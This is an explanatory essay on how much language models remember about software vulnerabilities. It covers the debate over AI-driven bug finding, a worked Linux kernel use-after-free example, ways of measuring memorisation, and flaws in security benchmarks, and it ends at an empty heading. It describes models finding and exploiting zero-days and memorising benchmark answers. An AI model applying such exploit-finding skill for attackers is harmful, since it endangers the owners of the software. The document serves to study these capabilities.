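# What Language Models Remember About Software Vulnerabilities

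## The claim that models already know the bugs

Software vulnerabilities are errors that let an attacker make a program do something its owner would not allow. Large language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, including source code, public records of vulnerabilities, their fixes and articles on how attackers exploited them. A model may therefore hold a good deal of information about vulnerabilities before anyone gives it a program to inspect. Security specialists disagree about how much it holds and what the information is good for.

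In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on 30 March 2026, Thomas and Erin Ptacek gave a very high estimate of what models already know. They argued that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has two bodies of knowledge before it reads any code. The first is a map of how the parts of large programs connect. For example, they wrote that the model "knows" whether KVM, the part of the Linux kernel (the operating system's core) that runs virtual machines, connects to the kernel's high-resolution timers, its queues for deferred work, or its performance monitoring. The second is "the complete library of documented 'bug classes'", which are recurring kinds of programming error that attackers can exploit. Their list includes stale pointers (references to memory the program has already given back), mishandled integers, and type confusion (treating one sort of data as another).

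Much of their forecast depends on this claim. In their account, finding a vulnerability means matching code against known bug classes and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty spot. Human specialists acquired the necessary background through long study. The Ptaceks recall exploit developers who learned the memory layouts of font libraries only because these offered a way into browsers. Few people would study a hospital's printer or a bank's router that closely, and the shortage of expert attention protected such targets. If a model already has the background, it only needs to search, which takes little effort.

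Eight days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar claim. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) credited language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", as well as intelligence and a thoroughness no human can match.

Both statements are expert judgements, and neither comes with a measurement of what a model remembers. *Thomas H. Ptacek* describes Ptacek's career as a security researcher and developer, which includes co-founding Matasano Security and, with Erin Ptacek, Latacora. The two statements are not independent, because Ptacek's essay draws on a week of conversations with veteran researchers and an interview with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is also the first author of the Anthropic text.

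The essay does report a result about finding bugs. Carlini ran one short request over every source file in a project, asking Claude for an exploitable flaw, then gave each resulting report back to the model to check. The Ptaceks put the success rate of this procedure at almost 100%. The result is only indirect evidence about memory. In its February write-up of related work, Anthropic said it gave the model ordinary tools such as debuggers, but no special instructions for using them and no added knowledge about how to find vulnerabilities. Any information the model had about bug classes therefore came from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or from the project's own files.

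Replies came quickly. The security researcher HD Moore called the essay "a great writeup" (*social @ 2026-03-30*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison summarized its explanation as "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force" (*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, 2026). Others asked for evidence. One reader on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, objected that the essay assumes its premise, and that talking to someone at Anthropic is a poor way to get objective data about Anthropic's models (comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, 2026).

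After pedro84 (2026) posted *Vulnerability research is cooked* to the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter called streetfighter64 put the KVM question to ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "all three", and the commenter asked whether any Linux expert could confirm it. A reply, apparently from Thomas Ptacek, began "I don't know, maybe it is?" and restated the general point about models' latent knowledge of important codebases, which left the essay's leading example without a verified answer.

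Another LWN commenter, wtarreau, said the kernel's security mailing list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, with AI-written junk accounting for the increase. In 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day, and most were now correct. These figures support the forecast of a flood, but they don't show whether the tools behind the reports remembered anything useful or simply read a lot of code. Lair (2026), in *From AI Agents to RCE*, instead attributes the advantage to the system that people build around a model.

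### One kernel bug and its records

A CVE is a numbered public record of one known vulnerability in one or more products. CVE-2024-41010, for example, is a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. MITRE's *CVE-2024-41010* (2024), the official record, shows that the Linux project reserved the number on 12 July 2024 and published the entry on 17 July.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a US government catalogue that collects CVE records and adds information to them. Its page *CVE-2024-41010 Detail* describes the flaw, links to the fixes and lists a weakness type, CWE-416. A CWE is an entry in a public hierarchy of weakness types, and thousands of CVEs can share one. CWE-416 is "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when something else may already be stored there.

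A patch is a change to the source code that repairs a fault. Daniel Borkmann wrote this one with Pedro Pinto, who had reported the bug, and explains the fault in *bpf: Fix too early release of tcx_entry*. The kernel passes network traffic through components called queueing disciplines, which an administrator can replace while the machine is running. Some of them depend on a small object in memory, which the kernel must keep for as long as any of them uses it. The code tracked this with a true/false flag. During a replacement, the kernel sets up the new component before it removes the old one. The flag was already true when the new component was set up, so it didn't change. Removing the old component then set the flag to false, and the kernel released the object even though the new component still referred to it.

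A counter solves the problem. Its value is one while a single component uses the object, two during the replacement, one again afterwards, and zero only when the last component has stopped using the object. The patch adds 15 lines and removes 10 across two files. One file declares the flag and the function that sets it, and the other calls that function whenever the kernel creates or removes a component. Each file looks unremarkable on its own, because one contains an ordinary flag and the other switches it on and off in an orderly way. To see the error, a reader has to read both files together and realise that two components can overlap.

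A subsystem is a part of a large program with its own code and maintainers. The patch title begins with "bpf", the kernel subsystem that runs small programs supplied by users, but one of the changed files belongs to the subsystem that schedules network traffic. Both halves of the Ptaceks' claim apply here, because use after free is a thoroughly documented bug class, and spotting this instance also takes some knowledge of how neighbouring parts of the kernel behave.

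Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model. The training procedure goes through a collection of text, has the model predict each next fragment, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or no text. A model with a cutoff at the end of June 2024 could not have learned about CVE-2024-41010 from its record or its patch. But the faulty code could well have been in the training data, because it was already public, though nobody had marked it as faulty.

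A cutoff date does not cleanly separate the bugs a model could have seen in training from those it could not. Borkmann's patch links to a mailing-list message dated 8 July 2024, nine days before the CVE record appeared, so training data collected up to a date in between could contain the complete explanation but no CVE number. Testers still use the cutoff because it is the simplest way to keep remembered answers out of a result. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic used Firefox and Windows bugs disclosed after its models' cutoff dates to test how fast the models could turn a new disclosure into an attack.

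### Three kinds of memory

"Knowing" a bug can mean at least three things. One is verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. To test for it, one could give a model the start of a sentence from the record, "The correct fix is to turn the miniq_active", and check whether it continues with the original's "boolean into a counter". A model could guess a continuation this short, so a serious test would need a longer passage.

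Factual recall is the ability to restate something from training in different words. For example, a model might be asked which product CVE-2024-41010 affects and what type of weakness it is. The answer is the Linux kernel and use after free. Some of these questions have no single right answer. *CVE-2024-41010 kernel* (Cascella, 2024), a Red Hat bug report, rates the flaw's severity as medium, while *CVE-2024-41010* (OSV, 2024), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, scores it 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. A model that answers "high" agrees with the database entry but contradicts the bug report.

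Pattern transfer means recognising in unfamiliar code a kind of error learned from other code. For example, a printer driver written last week might let two jobs share a buffer and use a true/false field to mark the buffer as in use. The model has to work out whether the driver can release the buffer while a job still needs it, and remembering CVE numbers or sentences about the kernel doesn't help with that.

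A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Because the explanation of CVE-2024-41010 circulated before its number did, a model could have learned the wording and still be unable to answer a question about the number. It could also have learned the number and the weakness type from a list without ever seeing the code.

A model can also know the name of a bug class without being able to find an instance of it. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (Jericho, 2026), a self-described AI skeptic's reply to the Ptaceks, describes an experiment with ChatGPT from a couple of years earlier. Jericho gave ChatGPT a code repository and asked it to find cross-site scripting, a very common web flaw in which a site passes an attacker's script on to other visitors. ChatGPT invented every vulnerability it reported, including some in files that did not exist,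 though it could presumably have defined cross-site scripting. The test is old, and current models do far better.

In the reverse case, transfer happens with nothing specific to recall, as when human researchers find a new bug. Pinto found the flag error before any record of it existed, and Hyunwoo Kim and Wongi Lee later reported it independently. A model whose training ended before July 2024 would be in the same position. It might have learned from hundreds of other faulty flags and counters, but it would still have to work out this one.

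### Reading a score or a report of a new bug

A test score often mixes these abilities. In late 2025, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. It then built a harder set from past Firefox CVEs. The vulnerabilities in both sets have a public history. Unless that history begins after the model's training cutoff, a correct answer may come from analysing the code, remembering a published account of the bug, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

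When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, the model referred to walkthroughs that other people had already published. It may have borrowed in other cases too, since a model can use a remembered solution without mentioning its source.

Partly for this reason, the team moved to zero-days, vulnerabilities that are not publicly known when someone finds or uses them. They reasoned that the model cannot have read about a bug nobody knew of. This rules out recall of that particular bug, but the model could still apply patterns learned from known bugs, since an unknown bug may closely resemble many recorded ones.

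Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 can find bugs by studying past fixes to look for similar bugs that nobody repaired, spotting patterns that tend to cause trouble, or understanding a piece of logic well enough to see what would break it (quoted by the security news site The Hacker News, 2026). Only spotting patterns depends mainly on what the model learned in training. Past fixes are usually there to read in a project's change history. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter m132 complained that in every case Anthropic documented, the real code analysis had failed and the model had fallen back on patterns from the change history or on well-known pitfalls of the programming language. Even if m132 is right, the cases only partly support the Ptaceks. They say models know things like language pitfalls, but a model that had never heard of the project could still search its change history.

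News reports seldom give enough detail to show whether a model matched a familiar mistake or reasoned through the code's logic. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. The expertise plainly came from the models, but they could have found the flaw by either method.

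The difference matters most when predicting the next result. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier expects models to do best on software like their training material, such as the Linux kernel and the major browsers, and worst, without expert help, on industrial control systems, medical devices and bespoke banking software. That too is a judgement, but if it is correct, a high score on kernel bugs is a poor guide to performance on a hospital's infusion pumps.

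The training material itself may impose another kind of limit. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* traces the skill of current agents to write-ups of hacking competitions, research papers and conference talks. The Ptaceks quote a researcher, "the smartest" they know, who accepts that agents will produce working zero-days in everything but regards these as variations on well-documented themes. Much technique is undocumented, and this researcher doubts that anyone can yet tell whether models will reproduce it. Jericho largely agrees about the most expensive exploits, but adds that most hacking has never needed them.

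## How vulnerability records and code enter a model's weights

Most companies that build language models do not disclose their training data, so the best evidence about it comes from open models, whose developers publish the data as well as the weights. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the StarCoder2 family of code models and The Stack v2, the collection of source code used to train it. The code comes from Software Heritage, an archive of public software, and the developers added bug discussions, proposed changes and documentation. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), an earlier StarCoder collection held 783 GB of code, 54 GB of GitHub issues (public threads where users report faults) and 32 GB of commits (records of individual changes to a project).

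### The copies of one bug

CVE-2024-41010, the Linux kernel flaw described earlier, could reach a model by several routes, starting with the faulty code itself. The Stack v2 keeps the latest available version of each GitHub repository's main branch. A later collection would therefore contain the repaired files from copies of the kernel whose owners had installed the update, but also the faulty files from copies whose owners had abandoned them before the fix.

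The Stack v2 was built to exclude code under copyleft licences, which require anyone distributing a modified version to share it on the same terms. The kernel has such a licence, so in principle StarCoder2 had little kernel code to learn from. But programmers copy files between projects, and the licence often gets lost. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced reused files to the project where each first appeared. In about two-thirds of cases, this was not the project that The Stack v2 listed as the source. Even a smaller, heavily filtered version of the collection held hundreds of thousands of files from projects with restrictive licences.

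The fix adds more copies of the old code, because Borkmann's patch contains the old lines along with the new lines and an explanation. The patch appeared on a mailing list and then in the kernel's history, which every updated copy of the repository includes. The CVE record repeats most of the explanation, and other databases have their own entries, so a crawl of the web could pick up the same few sentences many times.

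Researchers add further copies of vulnerability records and code. *CVEfixes* (2021) describes a method for automatically collecting the vulnerable and patched code behind NVD records into a labelled dataset. Some developers also train models on vulnerability records deliberately. *CVE-LLM* (2025) describes further training of an existing model, MPT-7B, on 350,000 vulnerability descriptions, 248,000 of them from the NVD.

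Because The Stack v2 is open, Jahanshahi and Mockus could search it for known vulnerabilities. They matched each file to World of Code, an archive of nearly all public version histories, and looked for later commits that changed exactly that version of the file and mentioned a CVE number. The smaller version of The Stack v2 has 87 million files. Of these, 19,944, or about one in 4,400, had a later version whose commit cited a CVE. The commits cited 6,947 different CVEs.

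The count may include files that never contained the flaw, because a commit that cites a CVE can change other files too, and it misses the many fixes that cite no CVE number. Borkmann's patch predates its CVE number, so this kind of search would miss CVE-2024-41010 unless someone who later copied the fix added the number.

Training data may contain the faulty version of some code, the repaired version, or both. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for 16,899 small Java bugs and their fixes. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%. Bugs found without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before repair, compared with 4,735 for pairs where neither version was found. A bug that lasts longer has more time to spread to other copies of the code. These were ordinary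 bugs, but vulnerabilities can also go unnoticed for years.

### Measuring what a model has kept

A model may retain little or nothing of a text in its training data. To find out how much it retained, researchers compare its predictions with the real text. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

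A passage is *extractable* with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) uses this definition, which comes from earlier work by Carlini and others.

*Average negative log-likelihood* (NLL) measures how unexpected the true text is to the model:

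NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first true token, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second after reading the first, and so on. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would score 0, and lower probabilities raise the score.

*N-gram accuracy* tests short stretches. The tester picks several starting points in a file, gives the model the true text up to each one, and has it write the next n tokens:

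n-gram accuracy = starting points where all n tokens match / all starting points

For example, the phrase "boolean into a counter" from the CVE record is four tokens if each word counts as one. A model that predicts each word from the words before it might give these four probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. It might also rate "flag" as more likely than "boolean" in the first position, with a probability of 0.45.

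- Greedy decoding writes "flag", so extraction fails.
- The NLL is (0.916 + 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.223) / 4, or about 0.34. That is low, and corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.71 per word.
- For 2-gram accuracy, start before each of the first three words. The first attempt fails and the other two succeed, because they begin from the true text. The score is 67%.

If the software instead picked each word at random according to its probability, it would produce the whole phrase about one time in four (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26).

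Extraction therefore misses passages that a model has only partly memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can miss, using *The Da Vinci Code* and Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B. The paper compares the book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book, which is good evidence of memorisation. But it would reproduce only 12.3% of the text word for word within 100,000 attempts.

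Extraction can also overstate memory when the passage is short. Cooper and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B, an open model, continue Wikipedia articles. It completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of passages written after its cutoff. About a quarter of the apparent successes could therefore be due to predictable text rather than memory. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. CVE records need this check because much of their wording is standard, and a model can complete the stock opening of a kernel record without remembering that particular record.

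NLL can be used to detect partial memorization, but a low value can also mean that the code is routine. Values can't be compared across model families, because each family divides text into tokens differently. Calculating NLL also requires the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

The choice of score also matters. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared buggy and fixed lines by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average NLL. By this measure, StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the training data, and in 44% when only the bug was. A score based on the least probable token in each line favoured the fix in 68% and 78% of pairs, respectively, so it mostly missed the influence of the training data that perplexity picked up.

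Trivial differences lower n-gram accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 70B put a line break in an otherwise correct sequence, which then counted as a failure. Common coding habits raise the score. Across the models tested, average 5-gram accuracy was 47% to 48% even on new projects they had probably never encountered.

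### What StarCoder2 could reproduce

Salerno and colleagues ran an extraction test on StarCoder2. They took random 300-token passages from the Java part of The Stack v2, kept those with more than three duplicates in the collection, and selected 1,000. The model had to reproduce the last 50 tokens of each passage. When given the preceding 100 tokens, the version with 15 billion weights (15B) succeeded on 45.5% of the passages and the 3B version on 38.9%.

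The 45.5% is a share of this attack set. It does not mean that the model can recite almost half of its training data, because the researchers chose only repeated passages, which earlier work had found easier to extract. Two of them also sorted the passages by content and agreed on 899:

| Content | Passages | Recovered from 3B | Recovered from 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and similar data | 164 | 76% | 81% |
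| Licences | 124 | 69% | 76% |
| Ordinary code | 388 | 30% | 35% |
| Documentation | 173 | 18% | 30% |
| Tests | 50 | 6% | 8% |

Licence text appears almost unchanged in a vast number of files. Databases also copy CVE descriptions from one another with few changes, while a faulty function is ordinary code. If the same pattern holds for vulnerabilities, a model should recite the description of a bug better than the code that contained it, though Salerno and colleagues did not test this.

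Reproduction rates are far lower when researchers do not select passages for repetition. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tested functions from the training data of four open models. It counted a function only if a similar model, without the extra training on that data, failed to reproduce it. The models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word, depending on the model and programming language. The stricter rule accounts for some of the difference from StarCoder2's 45.5%, but much of it is probably due to the choice of passages.

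### Bug benchmarks in 2024 and 2026

The study by Ramos and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it covers. It tested whether models had memorised the answers to well-known collections of bugs. The most widely used of these collections was Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs first released in 2014. The researchers measured negative log-likelihood (NLL) and 5-gram accuracy on the repaired files, which contain the answers, and on files from Java projects that appeared in 2024.

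| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new Java projects | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

There is strong evidence of memorisation in codegen-multi, a Salesforce model with a 2022 cutoff. Given the start of one repaired function, it reproduced the next lines of the solution exactly, including the programmers' comments. Llama 3.1 showed much less sign of memorisation, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to its far larger training set. The 70B model still showed some sign of it, with a negative log-likelihood on Defects4J about half that on the new projects. Some of that gap may exist because the new projects contain a different sort of code.

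Some newer models do remember specific bug fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 tasks, most of them bugs from public Python projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models over as many as 15 turns, to try to draw out the text of the tasks and their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the corrected line of code, which stopped usernames from ending in a line break. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word along with the code below it. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that one fix had added.

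The GPT-5.2 case is less convincing than some of the others because the hint almost described the fix, and a capable model might have worked out the rest. The wording of a comment is much harder to guess. OpenAI published selected examples without an overall rate, and the tasks were not drawn from CVE records. Still, the examples show that the leading models of early 2026 could recall particular fixes from very little context.

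### Why famous bugs leave a stronger trace

Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes slightly more likely to reproduce the passage's next words when given the preceding ones. Later training on other texts may weaken this effect if the passage appears only once, but repeated copies restore it.

Salerno and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by fine-tuning StarCoder2, which means training the finished model further on a smaller collection. They used 20,000 Java files and knew how often each passage occurred in them. After three passes through the files, the 3B model reproduced 4.9% of passages that occurred once, 23.7% of those that occurred twice, 45.1% of those that occurred three times and 63.1% of those that occurred more often. The model could already complete some of these passages before fine-tuning. Subtracting those leaves gains of 2.5, 17.2, 32.9 and 36.8 percentage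 points.

Larger models also memorise more, probably because they have more weights in which to store details, so learning one passage disturbs others less. Meeus and colleagues found that near-verbatim memorisation was up to 50% lower in OLMo-3 7B than in OLMo-3 32B, although both had trained on the same data.

A longer prompt leaves fewer possible continuations. Thousands of files may share their first few lines, but a 250-token passage will often appear in only one text and its copies. StarCoder2-15B reproduced 45.5% of the attack set from 100 tokens of context, 50.6% from 150 and 54.9% from 250. A question that gives only a CVE number supplies much less context than the first half of that CVE's record, so a model might fail the question and still be able to continue the record.

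Famous texts have more copies. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on 32 books and measured popularity by the number of Goodreads ratings. The correlation between a book's popularity and how closely the model's output matched it was 0.5. Given the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama 3 70B generated a close version of the entire book. Outputs for obscure books matched poorly, though some of those books may have been missing from the training data.

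Attention to vulnerabilities is at least as uneven. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes a corpus of prompts that people gave to AI security agents. The corpus contains 4,532 different CVE numbers, and the counts for the ten most frequent range from 20,163 for CVE-2017-10271, a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server, to 3,857 or fewer. These are prompts rather than general training data, but if the web is similarly uneven, a model will have had many chances to learn a few well-known CVEs and hardly any to learn most of the others.

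A model's ability to recite text can also be hidden. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost nothing from the books. After Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 short samples from other books, its score on *Alice* rose to around 90%. A chat model that cannot quote a CVE record may therefore still have the text in its weights.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had rewritten in different code with the same behaviour. An AI agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten sets of inputs, and the researchers counted a match if at least 80% of the results agreed. For OLMo-3 32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions passed this test but looked too different for a text comparison to catch, and the comparison model could not reproduce them. Some of these matches may reflect better programming ability rather than memory, because the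 comparison model also had less training overall.

OLMo-3 32B reproduced the behaviour of some Python functions but not their text. These functions had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with about 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Meeus and colleagues did not study vulnerable code separately. But if faulty logic works the same way, a model could strongly retain a mistake that many programmers make independently, even though no two instances share their wording. It could then retain a bug class much better than any single CVE in that class.

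## Asking models about past CVEs and bug classes without reference material

If models retain bug classes better than individual CVEs, they should do well on general questions about use-after-free bugs and badly on questions about particular CVEs. A closed-book test can check this by having the model answer from its weights, without documents, search or tools, and comparing its answers with the public record. The result depends heavily on the form of the question, because some questions contain much of the answer.

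### Starting from a CVE number

The strictest test gives the model only a CVE number. For CVE-2024-41010, the tester would turn off web search, open a new conversation and ask which product is affected, what type of flaw it is and how the developers fixed it. The right answers are the Linux kernel, CWE-416 (use after free) and replacing a true/false flag with a counter. A script can check the first two against the official record if it accepts variants such as "Linux". A person or a second model has to judge the third, because there are many ways to describe the same fix.

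A CVE number alone still gives the model some information. It contains a year, and *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that records with adjacent numbers often have similar content. A model that remembers a few kernel flaws numbered close to 41010 could guess the product for 41010 without remembering that record. It could also guess a product that has many records. If 12 of 100 test questions concern the kernel, a model that always answers "Linux kernel" scores 12% on products without remembering any of the records. To estimate this effect, the tester can mix in numbers that belong to no record and count how often the model names the kernel for them.

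The fix is harder to guess unless the tester has revealed the type of flaw. Mentioning "use after free", for example, narrows the likely repairs to a handful.

Scoring a model's answers by their similarity to the true text can hide wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues asked five models about older CVE records that had changed, without giving them any reference material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.78 to 0.80 for similarity but only 0.29 to 0.36 for correctness. Vulnerability descriptions share so much vocabulary that a model can describe the wrong flaw and still produce something close to the true text.

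### Starting from a description

The tester can also supply a description of a vulnerability and ask for its CWE. The prompt then contains the facts about the bug, but the model still needs to know the CWE catalogue. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the model briefly justifies its choice and ends with one of 263 possible CWEs. A random guess would be correct about 0.4% of the time, and always choosing a common type would do better.

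Some descriptions make the task trivial. The record for CVE-2024-41010 contains the words "use after free", so a model only has to know the number of the CWE entry with that name. It can answer correctly without ever having seen the record. Labelling the faulty code without a description would be much harder.

Asking for the CVE number is a better test of memory. There are hundreds of thousands of candidates, so a model can't get many right by luck. But advisories often include their own CVE number, sometimes inside a link, and the test is unreliable unless the tester deletes every copy.

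### Multiple-choice questions and chance

Most tests of general security knowledge use multiple choice. A question about bug classes might describe what a program does wrong and offer four names for the error. A script compares the chosen letter with the answer key, so it is easy to run thousands of questions. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, uses the same format.

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or picks at random among n options:

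share known = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If a model scores 44% on 100 four-option questions, the formula gives (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 25%. This means the model knows about 25 answers, guesses the other 75 and gets about 19 of those right by luck, for a total of 44.

Models can often rule out some wrong options even when they can't identify the right one. A model that could only ever eliminate one of four options, and guessed among the other three, would score 33%, which the formula that corrects for guessing would reduce to 11% rather than zero. Careless question writing can also inflate the corrected score, for instance if the right option is usually the longest. The correction matters much less near the top of the scale, where a score of 96% becomes about 95%.

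Random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. If a four-option question allows several correct answers and gives credit only for the exact set, there are 15 possible selections, and a random one is right about 7% of the time. Of the more than 2,000 questions in SecEval, 927 are of this kind. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the models tested gave a single choice on 10% to 33% of these questions. The instructions sometimes conflicted with the wording of the questions, so some of the lost points came from confusion about the format rather than missing knowledge.

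### The main security tests

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models work with threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. When presenting it, Alam and colleagues complained that existing tests in the field "focus mainly on memorization", but CTIBench still has a large knowledge part. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), its 2,500 multiple-choice questions draw on sources such as US government standards, European data protection law and two MITRE catalogues of attack methods. In other parts, the model reads a text and makes a judgement about it, such as the CWE or severity of a described flaw.

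*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a later test by much the same team, is designed to avoid going out of date. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), AthenaBench removes duplicate CVE and CWE items and keeps refilling its tasks from live sources, including the NVD.

The other well-known tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. According to *RedSage* (2026), CyberMetric takes its questions from standards, books and research papers; SecEval covers nine areas, including memory safety and web security; and SecBench has questions in Chinese and English. SECURE uses MITRE's catalogues, CVE records and advisories about industrial control systems.

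Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight tests using the same procedure. The table shows their results for the two strongest commercial models of the ten. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models.

| Test | Questions | What the model receives | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 500 | General question, four options | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| SECURE, CWE part | part of 2,502 | Question about weakness types, with options | 95.0% | 95.0% |
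| AthenaBench, knowledge part | part of 8,100 | Question about threat intelligence | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| RedSage-Bench, five parts | 30,000 | General question, with options | 86.4–93.2% | 87.2–93.6% |
| SecBench, English part | 661 | General question, with options | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| MMLU, computer security | 100 | General question, four options | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| SecEval | 2,189 | General question, one or more correct options | 82.0% | 71.8% |
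| CTIBench, knowledge part | 2,500 | Question about threat intelligence, with options | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| CTIBench, CWE part | 1,000 | CVE description | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| AthenaBench, CWE part | part of 8,100 | CVE description | 71.5% | 73.6% |

The CWE part of SECURE is the most relevant line in the table for bug classes. Both models get 95% of these questions right. Frontier models therefore know the standard catalogue of weaknesses very well, which supports the Ptaceks' claim at least as far as definitions go. None of the tests in the table has models recall the product, flaw and fix from a bare CVE number, so we can infer almost nothing from a score of 96% on CyberMetric about how many of the records a model remembers.

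Scores fall to between 71% and 76% when the model has to name the CWE for a described flaw, even though the description supplies the facts. One reason is that the model has no list of options. Another is that several CWEs may fit the same flaw, but the answer key accepts only one. Both models score slightly lower on AthenaBench's version of the task than on the older one in CTIBench. The small gap is consistent with the task depending more on reading than on remembering the record, but the newer descriptions may also be in the training data, so the comparison can't confirm this.

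On questions that rely on recall, models do better when the facts are widely known. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) found in *CyberCertBench* that leading models match human experts on questions about general networking and IT security based on professional certifications. The models were less accurate on vendor-specific details and on formal standards such as IEC 62443, which covers industrial systems. Individual CVEs are usually more obscure than either.

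The newest tests are moving away from closed-book questions. *CTIConnect* (2025) tests whether a model can find and combine information across CVE, CWE and MITRE's catalogues of attacks. It contains 1,859 expert-checked questions, according to *CortexCTI* (2026), which ran it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This kind of task is closer to how an analyst would use a model, but a good score may reflect good searching rather than memory.

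### How much the scoring can distort

A model's score can depend more on the test procedure than on what the model knows. On the CWE part of CTIBench, the original script could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4. Both were correct, and the script ignored the rest, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. With a consistent procedure, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

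GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem on SecEval. The original script limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran the model required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The script then picked stray letters out of the error messages as answers and reported a score of 0.3%, compared with 82.0% under the standardised procedure. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one test. The methods behind published rankings of security knowledge, especially older ones, therefore need careful checking.

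Answer keys also contain mistakes. Berriche and colleagues selected questions where most models disagreed with the key, then had an automated checker look up 998 of them. It found errors in 238 keys (24%). The rate across all questions would be much lower, because these questions were selected as suspicious.

Recall is also hard to separate from analysis by comparing tests. Four language models sorted a sample of the questions into knowledge and analysis, putting over 95% of those from CyberMetric, SecBench, RedSage-Bench and MMLU under knowledge and over 95% of those from AthenaBench under analysis. Yet a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across all 23 tasks. Models that were good at one kind of question were generally good at the other. This is unsurprising with only ten models of very different strength, but it makes a high score on a "knowledge" test weak evidence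 of memory in particular.

### Direct tests of recall by CVE number

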